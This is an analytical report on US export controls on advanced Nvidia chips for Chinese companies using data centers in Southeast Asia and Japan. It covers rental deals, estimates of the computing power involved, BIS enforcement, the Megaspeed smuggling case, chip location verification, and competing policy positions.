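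| Sydney | 10,000 B300s at first | $521 million | $800 million |

At both sites the customer pays about one and a half times the cost of the chips within three years, or roughly $3 per chip per hour if the contracts cover only these chips. The totals match a Financial Times report from later in the year, quoted by Wccftech, that contracts for much of Datasection's stock of 15,000 Blackwell chips were worth over $1.2 billion.

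Datasection has described its customer only as one of the world's largest cloud firms. The Financial Times' sources said the customer was Tencent, which dealt with Datasection through a third party. Asked about this, chief executive Norihiko Ishihara replied, "I don't say yes; I don't say no," according to Asianet Newsable.

Chip exports to Japan and Australia did not require a license, and Datasection is not Chinese, so the deal appears to have been lawful. Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote in May that such rentals were not "clandestine or illicit". It also found that Chinese customers had reserved much of Southeast Asia's new computing capacity for five to seven years. A five-year contract signed in 2025 would run until 2030, long after the operator starts to need a license to continue it.

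### Moving the headquarters

Before November 2026, a company that actually moved its headquarters from China to Singapore and kept no Chinese parent could lawfully buy chips there without a license. Few, if any, Chinese AI developers appear to have done this.

The nearest case of a company relocating is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that a Chinese gaming firm spun off in 2023, though it is a poor example because it was a new business that rented chips to others. Asia Times reports that Megaspeed bought nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a Malaysian subsidiary, for data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve Chinese clients. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Alibaba was one of those clients. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether some of Megaspeed's chips went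 on to China.

### How much computing power is involved?

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives the most complete estimate. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, calculated by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s.

| How Chinese companies get the computing power | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
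|---|---|---|
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Total | 2,800,000 | 1,800,000 to 4,800,000 |

Remote access is the largest item, at about 36 percent of the total, but ChinaTalk trusts this estimate least, calling it "the mother of all uncertainties". The estimate starts with a list of known or suspected clusters and a range of possible sizes for each. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws random values from those ranges many times and adds them up. The simulation also uses a multiplier for undiscovered clusters. There is little evidence for the multiplier because the four big American cloud providers all declined to tell ChinaTalk how much of their capacity serves Chinese companies.

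The INF Tech, ByteDance and Tencent deals total about 133,000 H100-equivalents, an eighth of ChinaTalk's median estimate. Much of the rest depends on a cluster in Johor that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance. ChinaTalk calls this cluster the biggest variable in its estimate. Projects in Southeast Asia make up the largest part of the estimate, but ChinaTalk gives no separate total for them.

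The category includes clusters that Chinese companies built for themselves, so some of the chips their subsidiaries bought may already be in it. Adding "hundreds of thousands" to the million could count some chips twice.

Nick Corvino separately estimated for ChinaTalk how many chips Chinese companies would need for the AI work they do. The result was also about 2.8 million, and the two authors compared results only after they had finished. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Corvino had to assume what share of the chips is working at any moment. Corvino chose 20 percent from a range of 10 to 30, and each percentage point changes the answer by about 186,000 H100-equivalents, so a different choice within that range could have given a very different total. The method also can't show how much of the computing power is abroad.

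*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a much wider range for rented computing power, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. For the upper limit, King starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, then subtracts those that went to China or to companies that don't rent chips out, and those that the leading American AI labs use. That leaves about 9 million that someone could rent, though Chinese companies obviously don't rent them all. The lower limit is the total of the rentals that journalists have reported, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it.

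King's lower figure would add more than 60 percent to the computing power Chinese companies have at home, so rentals would make up at least 37 percent of the combined total, very close to ChinaTalk's share. Chan reports that in October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. That estimate predates the remote access rule.

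A third is therefore a reasonable working figure, but the agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because they draw on many of the same news reports and the same chip sales data from the research group Epoch AI. If journalists have missed a large cluster, or counted one that was never finished, all the estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

Tencent's budget is one sign that they may have missed a lot. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, including rentals, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). The Datasection contracts would account for about $400 million of that. Some of the rest was presumably for H200s in China, but some could have been for large deals abroad that nobody has reported.

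Epoch AI's figures for the chips China owns exclude both smuggled and rented chips, so they are not directly comparable with totals that include either. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a separate Epoch AI report, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's median was lower, but a single criminal case involving $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

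### Why Southeast Asia and Japan?

Chinese firms probably used data centers in Southeast Asia and Japan rather than the Gulf mainly because chips were easier to get there. Before November 2026, a local company in Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore or Japan could buy Nvidia's best chips without a US license. An operator in the United Arab Emirates needed a license because of where the chips were going, so building for a Chinese customer took longer in the Gulf, despite its cheap energy.

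Malaysia also had far more land and electricity available than Singapore. In 2019, Singapore stopped approving new data centers for several years because they used so much of both, and developers turned to Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

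*'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia's 117 data center projects have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. Only 55 were operating in November 2026. ByteDance's 500 racks would need around 60 megawatts for the servers themselves, a tiny part of what Malaysia has planned.

Southeast Asia is also close to China. A signal takes about 33 milliseconds to travel from Shantou, on the Guangdong coast, to Singapore and back (according to the blogger kdwalmsley in *"Experts" wrong again*), which is too short a delay for a chatbot user to notice.

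TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have been training their latest language models in Singapore and Malaysia, with a steady shift abroad since April 2025. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. ChinaTalk argues that network delay probably prevents Chinese companies from using chips abroad for large-scale training, but this seems wrong. The chips exchange data constantly during training, but they are in the same building, and an engineer in Beijing only needs to start the job and watch it.

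Chinese law may be a bigger obstacle than distance. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article pointed out that China restricts sending its users' personal data abroad, which limits what a company can train on in Johor. Some companies have reportedly carried training data out of China in suitcases full of storage drives. Host countries' laws were less of a problem, at least in Indonesia, where Sinha said Chinese and American customers face the same regulation.

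### After the May 2026 guidance

Little evidence shows what Chinese companies did in the months after BIS confirmed that their subsidiaries needed licenses. They could keep using the chips they had, so they did not have to close any data centers. A Chinese commentator quoted by Asia Times wrote that suppliers had begun to "hit the brakes" on orders they had not yet shipped, but named no supplier or canceled order.

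Asia Times mostly reported predictions. One commentator expected companies to hide purchases behind more intermediaries or switch to renting. Renting would have made sense because large rentals still needed no license, but no published figures show how many companies switched. Another commentator wrongly suggested that the affected data centers could buy H200s instead. A Chinese subsidiary needs a license for those too, and BIS presumes denial.

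### After the November 2026 rule

The remote access rule was about two weeks old in early December, and operators with existing Chinese customers had until February to get licenses. The clearest effects so far are on companies' schedules and budgets.

Z.ai, a Beijing AI developer, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. Cornelißen reports that the company had moved its target to the end of the year and that the release might slip into 2027. Moonshot expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

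The chip rule may not be the only cause of either. American companies were also making it harder to train other models on their models' output, a technique called distillation, and the same reports cite both causes.

*Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* cites four people who said that all three companies were moving some of their planned 2027 spending on Nvidia to Chinese suppliers. Tencent was considering moving as much as half. It expected Huawei to remain its largest Chinese supplier and might buy more from Enflame, a chipmaker it has invested in. Alibaba planned to spend more on chips from its T-Head unit, and ByteDance on chips it designs itself. None had settled on an amount, because they were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule.

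Chinese firms may not be able to buy as many Chinese chips as they want. The same sources said Chinese factories could not keep up with demand. The November rule also made it harder for Chinese designers to use factories abroad, and TSMC had suspended some of their orders for advanced chips. So part of the money may go unspent. Three sources expected Chinese cloud providers' total investment in AI to slow. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on November 19 that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data center capacity.

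Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the rule "sets everyone back in China" if they had started "leasing or building capacities outside of China". Chan reports that Lau expected delays to Tencent's own models but also predicted that Chinese companies would come to rely on Chinese chips in the long run.

Nvidia H200 chips in China have not made up the shortage of computing power. When the rule came out, the Chinese government was holding back most imports of the chips, and Nvidia had stopped shipping them to China.

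Reporters also have not described any Chinese company moving its work out of the five named countries. A company that needs only a few hundred chips might benefit from going to Japan, but one renting on ByteDance's scale would exceed the threshold there too.

Investors in Malaysia had become more cautious but had not left. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy there, told Mustaffa that projects that depend heavily on Chinese customers could have trouble finding funding. One anonymous former manager of a Malaysian data center project said that up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen", because operators had reserved large amounts of electricity in advance, half of it for Chinese clients. This forecast assumes that nearly all of those clients will leave and that nobody will replace them.

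## How are the rules enforced in other countries?

Enforcement abroad depends mostly on sellers, who have to check a buyer before they ship and risk heavy penalties if they ignore warning signs. BIS can inspect a data center after the chips arrive, but it has few officers overseas and needs the host government's cooperation. Inspectors can see whether chips are missing, but they have a much harder time finding out who really controls the company that owns the chips or who is using them over a network.

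The biggest test of enforcement abroad so far is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. US authorities have investigated it since 2024 and put it on the Entity List in November 2026, but no court has found that it broke the law.

### Checks before the sale

Suppose an American server maker gets an order for 1,000 H200s from a distributor in Singapore, which will deliver them to a data center in Johor. The server maker has to find out who will own the servers and trace that company's ownership to its ultimate parent. It also checks everyone in the transaction against the Entity List and asks whether the data center will rent computing power to Chinese companies.

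BIS's May 2025 guidance lists warning signs for sellers, including a customer with a hidden parent company, a weak electricity supply, or a founding date after October 2022, when the chip controls began. A company founded after the controls began may exist to get around them, but many honest cloud companies are just as young. Aolani, which rents computing power to ByteDance in Malaysia, was founded in late 2023, and its rentals appear to have been lawful at the time.

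The guidance also calls for extra scrutiny of data centers above 10 megawatts. That is enough power for roughly 7,600 H200s, ten times the number at which the remote access rule requires a license. A seller who looks closely only at sites above 10 megawatts could therefore miss a much smaller one that needs a license for its Chinese tenant.

The customer then certifies in writing who will use the chips and for what. Dishonest customers will sign too, but prosecutors can bring charges over a false statement, sometimes under the host country's own law.

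Resale makes the rules harder to enforce abroad. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a supply chain in which a few large distributors sell to many small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they had "knowledge" that it meant to divert them. The reseller itself is liable, even if it is a foreign company that has never dealt with an American one.

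In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators quote BIS guidance that "self-blinding", or avoiding unfavorable information, does not protect a company from liability. They add that it would count against the company in an enforcement case.

### Inspections after delivery

Companies do some of the checking. Nvidia asked Super Micro and Dell, which build servers with its chips, to audit customers in Southeast Asia and confirm that they still had the servers, according to a report from The Information cited by Fortune (2025).

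BIS's own method is the end-use check, in which officers visit the site and compare the equipment with the paperwork. For the order in Johor, they would count the servers and read the serial numbers on a sample. They would need an accurate inventory list, and Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS often doesn't have one. Its license and export records show how many chips a company has received over time, not how many should be in the building today. The EAR don't generally require companies to keep inventory logs, although BIS does require them from data centers in its Validated End User program, which approves certain buyers in advance.

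Inspectors can also be fooled. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to send servers to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary, someone allegedly put the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers on non-working replicas to pass inspections after the real servers had gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data center's local law firm while the inspectors were there. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of everyone who meets them and make sure that the machines run.

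Video inspections are cheaper than visits but easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate convincing footage. A less familiar idea is the random return request, in which BIS or an auditor would pick a few chips by serial number and tell the operator to send them back at short notice. An operator that had already diverted those chips to China would have trouble returning them in time.

### How much can BIS check?

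BIS has a small staff for this job. In 2025 it had fewer than 600 employees and about a dozen export control officers posted abroad, one of whom covered both Southeast Asia and Australia. In recent years it has made more than a thousand end-use checks a year, but these covered every kind of controlled product, from aircraft parts to laboratory equipment. Malaysia alone had 55 data centers operating in November 2026.

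The administration has requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, more than twice the $191 million it received in 2025. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully close the gap, and they also blame outdated technology. They would rather have accredited private auditors do much of the work, but no accreditation system exists yet.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) say their results are already strong. They report that the Trump administration has charged 17 defendants in six chip smuggling investigations, and that export control penalties are 18 times as high as under the Biden administration. The penalty claim is hard to interpret because BIS fined the disk drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023, and 18 times that fine alone would be $5.4 billion. The departments must be comparing something narrower than total penalties, but they don't explain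 what.

### Penalties and the Entity List

For a civil violation, BIS can impose a fine of up to about $374,000 (the 2025 figure) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If the 1,000 H200s for Johor cost $30 million, the maximum fine would be $60 million. BIS generally doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to break the rules to impose a civil fine. Willful violations are crimes, each punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. BIS can also bar a violator from taking part in any American exports.

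BIS's guidelines roughly halve the starting point for the fine if a company reports its own violation. Exporters who shipped to Chinese subsidiaries during the disputed year before May 2026 therefore have a reason to disclose those shipments. But a company that does so gives up its best defense, that it reasonably believed it didn't need a license.

These penalties work best against companies with people or money in the United States. BIS can fine a foreign reseller without going to court but may struggle to collect. Prosecutors can indict a foreigner but can't try one they can't bring to the United States.

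The Entity List avoids this problem because it restricts the foreign company's suppliers. Once BIS lists a company, anyone who sends it an item subject to the EAR needs a license. For Megaspeed, BIS reviews license applications under a presumption of denial. The requirement covers spare parts and ordinary servers as well as AI chips, so a listed data center may have trouble keeping its existing machines running.

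BIS also needs much less evidence to list an entity than a prosecutor needs to convict one. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, makes the decision. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the rule on Megaspeed cites a "significant risk" of diversion but no actual diversion.

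### Who owns Megaspeed?

The Chinese government owns 7Road, the gaming company that spun off Megaspeed, according to Senator Cotton's office (2025). According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia says its own checks found no problem with Megaspeed and describes it as wholly owned by a company outside China, with no shareholders in China.

Both descriptions could be true, since a company can leave its Chinese parent and find a new owner. If Megaspeed had done so and ran its business from Singapore, it would have fallen outside the ultimate-parent test. Former US officials told The New York Times that Megaspeed's links to China and to sanctioned firms should have ruled out the sales anyway, but links alone do not meet the test.

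Megaspeed's total assets rose about 90-fold from late 2023 to 2024, to almost $3 billion, according to Singapore corporate records cited in an Associated Press story, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). Its revenue rose from nothing in 2023 to more than $294 million in 2024. *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), ABS News Service's copy of the Times investigation, puts its Nvidia purchases at $2 billion over about a year from mid-2024. Tom's Hardware adds that Megaspeed was planning to buy another $3.2 billion worth of systems before it stopped in July 2025.

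Investigators suspect that some of the hardware went to China. In December 2025, the aggregator Crypto News Navigator reported that Megaspeed had imported far more Nvidia hardware than usage data could account for. Smuggling could explain such a gap, but so could servers waiting for a building or a power connection.

### The investigation

According to the two departments' statement, the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean law enforcement. They also interviewed Alice Huang, whom the statement calls Megaspeed's chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side of the case.

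Singapore police told CNBC in October 2025 that they were investigating "suspected breaches of our domestic laws", according to Newsio. Crypto News Navigator reports that they had also questioned Alice Huang and restricted her travel. Malaysia's trade ministry said at the time that it saw no clear evidence of violations.

BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List in November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. It listed seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including several in the Megaspeed group. BIS probably had to name each one because the Affiliates Rule, which might have covered subsidiaries automatically, was on hold.

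By then the case had become a political scandal. BNN Bloomberg's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026) reports that Huang resigned on November 12 after news of an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), whom US officials suspect of spying for China. The Chinese government denies trying to ensnare him, and prosecutors have not charged her. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later, on November 23, saying that senior US officials had given the board input and that it was confident his return posed no national security risk. The board is still investigating. Nvidia has also set up a committee on export controls and is looking for its first chief compliance officer.

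The remote access rule came out during those 11 days. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal. The rule might not have prevented the smuggling that investigators suspect, since smuggling chips into China already violated older rules.

On December 8, prosecutors expanded the Super Micro case to include Megaspeed. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announces charges against Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese electronics executive, and alleges that the defendants diverted servers to China for Megaspeed, its customers, and others. Prosecutors say some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

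*DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) reports that Shao allegedly paid for servers and helped arrange their shipment to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, allegedly told a broker to use a Japanese front company to buy more than 1,000 servers and send them to Megaspeed. The indictment also alleges that an unnamed Megaspeed executive kept a leading role after stepping down as managing director in 2023. If so, a seller who checked only the company's official filings could have misjudged who was running it.

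### What the companies answer, and what is proved

Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" it had exported chips to China. It now says it takes US export law "extremely seriously" and cooperated with the inspections. According to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), it has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips and verify its compliance. A complete count would be good evidence against the smuggling allegation, at least for chips Megaspeed bought in its own name, but it would not show whether the company was Chinese-controlled when it bought them.

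*'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Nvidia as saying that it blocked Megaspeed voluntarily, without an Entity List entry or an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company that it needs a license to supply a particular customer. The lack of a formal warning gives Nvidia some defense for the period before May 2025, when Commerce asked for the sales records, but its duty to look into red flags did not depend on receiving a letter.

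Jensen Huang spoke to two House committees for 11 hours on December 1. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang now accepted that some Nvidia chips had reached China, which he had previously denied. Republicans on the committee said Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made, or why it stopped.

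Members of both parties are also asking why the government took so long. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner, Gioino reports. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, has asked Lutnick for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025. At a hearing on December 3, Elizabeth Warren asked "why our government let him do that", referring to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

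Few of these charges have reached a verdict. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Shao and a third defendant, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, are at large. A broker in the original case, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, signed a plea agreement in September 2026, which suggests prosecutors have a cooperating witness, or at least a strong case against one participant. The December indictment does not charge Megaspeed itself.

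### Two cases with guilty pleas

In July 2025, Cadence Design Systems, an American company that makes chip design software, pleaded guilty and agreed to a $140 million settlement for supplying China's National University of Defense Technology. The university had been on the Entity List since 2015 because of its work on supercomputers. The orders came under another name, Central South CAD Center, but some Cadence employees in China knew or had reason to know that the real customer was the university.

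In the other case, a Texas company called Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling AI chips. They had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, using false paperwork that hid what the goods were and where they were going.

Both cases centered on a clearly false identity or document, and the goods were for users in China. Neither involved chips that stayed in a Chinese subsidiary's data center in another country. The headquarters requirement for such data centers and the terms "headquartered" and "ultimate parent" appear to be untested in court.

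### Why BIS needs the host government

BIS agents have no police powers in Johor. They can't enter a data center, seize its records or make anyone answer questions unless the company agrees or the Malaysian authorities help. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that following chips through foreign companies may be impractical without formal agreements between governments.

Enforcement also depends on the host government's interests. Its police will usually investigate a false customs declaration or a fraud, because these are crimes under local law. But a Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company that buys H200s and runs them in Johor may have broken no Malaysian law. It pays for electricity, employs local people and has deceived no one in Malaysia. So a host government can help a great deal against smuggling but have little reason, or legal basis, to act against the offshore data centers that the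 headquarters rule covers.

In October 2022, BIS adopted a policy to put pressure on governments that prevent end-use checks. If BIS can't complete a check within 60 days, it can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes trade more difficult. After another 60 days, it can start moving the company to the Entity List. China, which had delayed many checks, began allowing more within months of the policy.

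In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security goes further and threatens countries that "tolerate evasion". It may restrict imports from them, require more licenses for chips, or give them a worse status in the export control system. It may also put foreign companies and people involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily bar exports to them. Import restrictions would be the most drastic measure, because they could hurt industries unrelated to data centers.

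BIS does not say what counts as a government tolerating evasion. Ignoring forged customs papers presumably would. It is less clear whether declining to investigate who owns a data center would count, if the government's own law gives it no reason to ask.

### What host governments have done

Since July 14, 2025, **Malaysia** has required a permit to export, transship or move high-performance American AI chips through the country. The requirement gives the government a legal basis for stopping chips bound for China, but it doesn't restrict who may own chips that stay in Malaysia. In 2026 the government said that data centers there must comply with US chip rules, and it planned to alert them to companies on the US blacklist. Malaysia has strong incentives both to satisfy Washington, because its data center industry depends on American chips, and to keep its Chinese customers.

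**Singapore** has gone furthest in bringing cases. In February 2025, it charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment, in a case involving about $390 million. According to Fortune, home affairs minister K. Shanmugam said the investigation began with an anonymous tip, not at another country's request, and was not directly tied to US export controls. Singapore says it is not obliged to enforce another country's unilateral controls, but it expects companies to take them into account. This position lets it cooperate with the United States without appearing to apply US law on its territory.

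Public enforcement has been much less prominent in Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. All three want data centers, and some of the available investment is Chinese. Thailand's investment board approved a $3.8 billion data hosting project for TikTok in January 2025, and TikTok later announced a very large data center in Ceará, Brazil.

### China's response

China's Commerce Ministry objects to American rules that apply to companies outside the United States, and it might retaliate against those that comply. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could violate US export controls. The ministry replied that any organization or person who carried out the American measures, or helped carry them out, could be violating China's law against foreign sanctions.

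That warning concerned Huawei's chips, but Beijing could make the same argument against a data center operator that evicts a Chinese tenant to satisfy BIS. A Malaysian operator with no business in China could probably ignore the threat, but a large American or Japanese cloud company with offices in Shanghai would have more to lose. Beijing has used the threat sparingly so far, and it would be awkward to punish a company for supplying too few Nvidia chips while restricting imports of them.

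### Can a chip show where it is?

Inspectors can't visit every data center, so researchers have proposed using the chips themselves to help verify their location. The simplest method measures how long a message takes to travel. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature shows that the reply came from that chip, and the delay sets an upper limit on its distance from the server.

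Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Because the message has to go both ways, the maximum distance is:

distance in kilometers ≤ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometers. It could be in Johor, but not in China or in Jakarta, which is nearly 900 kilometers away. A reply from the Chinese city of Shantou, about 2,800 kilometers away, would take at least 28 milliseconds.

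An operator can delay a reply to make a chip look farther away but can't make the signal travel faster, so a quick reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply could mean that someone has moved the chip or just that the network is busy, and would call for more measurements or a visit.

The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because a cheap computer in Johor could then respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. It also gives no information about a chip that is switched off. Avellar and Grunewald note that it is of limited use during shipping and storage, so it would not help inspectors track hundreds of thousands of H200s in a Hong Kong warehouse. They still rate it highly because it costs little and doesn't require access to the building.

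| Check | What it can establish | Effectiveness, as rated by Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|
| Shipping documents | Where the chips were supposed to go | Low |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in the building | High |
| Random return request | Whether the operator still has a chip | High |
| Message delay | Roughly where a working chip is | High |
| Customer screening | Who owns the buyer | Medium |
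| Audit of a cloud provider | How much computing power each customer gets | Medium |

In December 2025, Nvidia confirmed that it had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location in this way. A smuggler would have no reason to install it. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make location checks mandatory for advanced chips and require exporters to report signs of diversion to BIS. The bill does not appear to have become law.

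Even a perfect location check would not show who owns a data center. If a Beijing company bought the Johor data center, the chips would not move, so the check would return the same result as before. BIS would have to learn about the sale from company records, which may list only a holding company in the Cayman Islands.

Location reports from chips don't reveal rentals either. The 2,304 Blackwell chips that INF Tech arranged to rent would correctly report that they were in Jakarta while engineers in Shanghai used them. An audit of the operator's customer accounts could reveal this, since the operator has to know how many chips it has assigned to each customer to bill them. But if the customer is a broker that resells the time, the audit will show the broker's name, and the auditor will have to ask the broker for its records, possibly in yet another country.

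## Should Chinese-owned data centers abroad face stricter rules than those in China?

Chinese-owned data centers abroad probably shouldn't face stricter rules than those in China, at least for a chip like the H200. Most of the reasons to keep it out of a Chinese company's data center in Johor apply at least as strongly in Shanghai. There is a better case for making Chinese companies abroad rent chips rather than own them, but that doesn't justify a harsher review for an owner in Johor than for one in Shanghai.

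Few people have argued directly about whether the rules should differ between Chinese-owned data centers abroad and those in China. Some want to block chip sales to both, and others want to allow them to both. Those who think location matters disagree about which location is safer.

### Four positions

Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, argues for denying advanced chips to Chinese companies everywhere. Feith handled technology and national security at the National Security Council and is now at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. Feith says China has excellent engineers and plenty of energy, but what it most lacks is chips. Chips will probably decide the contest, because developers with more computing power can train larger models and run more experiments. Feith thinks a chip's location hardly matters, because if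 a Chinese company rents one in Southeast Asia, or in Ashburn, Virginia, "most of the strategic benefit flows to China."

Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the same committee, took a similar position at its hearing on December 3. According to Hendrix's transcript, Scott wanted the door "slammed shut" on advanced chips going to China, and said that Chinese developers' remote use of chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand "cannot be tolerated." The researcher Michelle Nie had called the lack of controls on cloud computing "a glaring gap" in a July essay excerpted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*.

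Nvidia's chief executive takes nearly the opposite view. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the December hearing that the United States does best when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology." Taken literally, that includes data centers in Johor as well as Shanghai. His reasoning is that developers who build on Nvidia's chips and on CUDA, its software for programming them, come to depend on an American supplier, and their money pays for the next generation of American chips. Huang also thinks America should get the best chips first and have more of them than any other country, so he isn't asking for unlimited sales.

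Huang's record makes him a less credible advocate for this position. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* reports that he was once certain nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, and he now says no company can stop smuggling alone. The argument about dependence could still be right, but any plan for conditional sales relies on sellers to check their customers, and Nvidia, the largest seller, misjudged how well those checks were working.

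A third view is that if Chinese developers are going to use American chips, they should use them outside China. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, made this case in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* a week before the remote access rule came out. They argue that when Chinese developers use chips abroad, the profits go to American companies, and the United States can monitor the work and cut off access "almost instantly." Chinese companies also have slightly less reason to use Chinese chips. However, this argument supports letting Chinese developers rent chips abroad, and it is weaker if a Chinese company owns the data center.

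The Trump administration holds the fourth position, in the sense that the present rules are its policy, but no official seems to have defended this combination of rules in public. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have to defend it before the Senate Banking Committee, which has authorized a subpoena if he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17, as Mollman and Feldman report in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

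| | Chinese-owned, in China | Chinese-owned, abroad | Rented abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feith | Deny | Deny | Restrict |
| Huang | Sell | Sell | Sell |
| Patel and colleagues | Riskier than abroad | Weaker case than renting | Allow |
| Present rules | H200s case by case | Presumption of denial | Case by case above the threshold |

The best defense of the present rules is that applying China's more lenient license policy in Johor might release far more computing power there. The American cap and Beijing's import limits both hold down the number of H200s in China, but neither applies in Johor. Chinese companies abroad can still rent machines that another company owns. By refusing to let them buy, BIS takes away only the option that is hardest to control.

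This defense relies too much on Beijing continuing to resist H200s. Feith suspects that Chinese resistance did as much as American discipline to keep the chips out of China, and Beijing could change its mind at any time. About 600,000 H200s were already in Hong Kong in November. BIS could also make up for the lack of an offshore cap by counting offshore chips toward the existing one.

### Can Washington switch off a data center in Johor?

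The answer depends mostly on who runs the data center. Measured by investment value, American companies operated 48 percent of the data center projects outside the United States that Richardson and colleagues studied, and 56 percent of those meant for AI. These companies must obey American law wherever their machines are. They can keep records of what their customers use and stop serving them, which supports Patel and colleagues' claim. But the study's data end in 2024, before the largest known deals in Southeast Asia, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the investment value.

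The host country, the operator's home country and the customer's home country may all claim legal authority over one data center. Richardson and colleagues point out that a claim only has practical effect if the government can enforce it or the company cooperates.

A Malaysian landlord would probably give in to American pressure because it needs new chips, though perhaps not immediately. If a Chinese company owns and runs the data center, the US government has no one inside it to ask for help. It could put the company on the Entity List, which would cut off spare parts and gradually degrade the data center. It could also ask Malaysia to seize the servers or turn off the electricity, but Malaysia might refuse. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang describes the company's new Fleet Intelligence tool as a way to detect and prevent smuggling, not as a way to shut chips down remotely.

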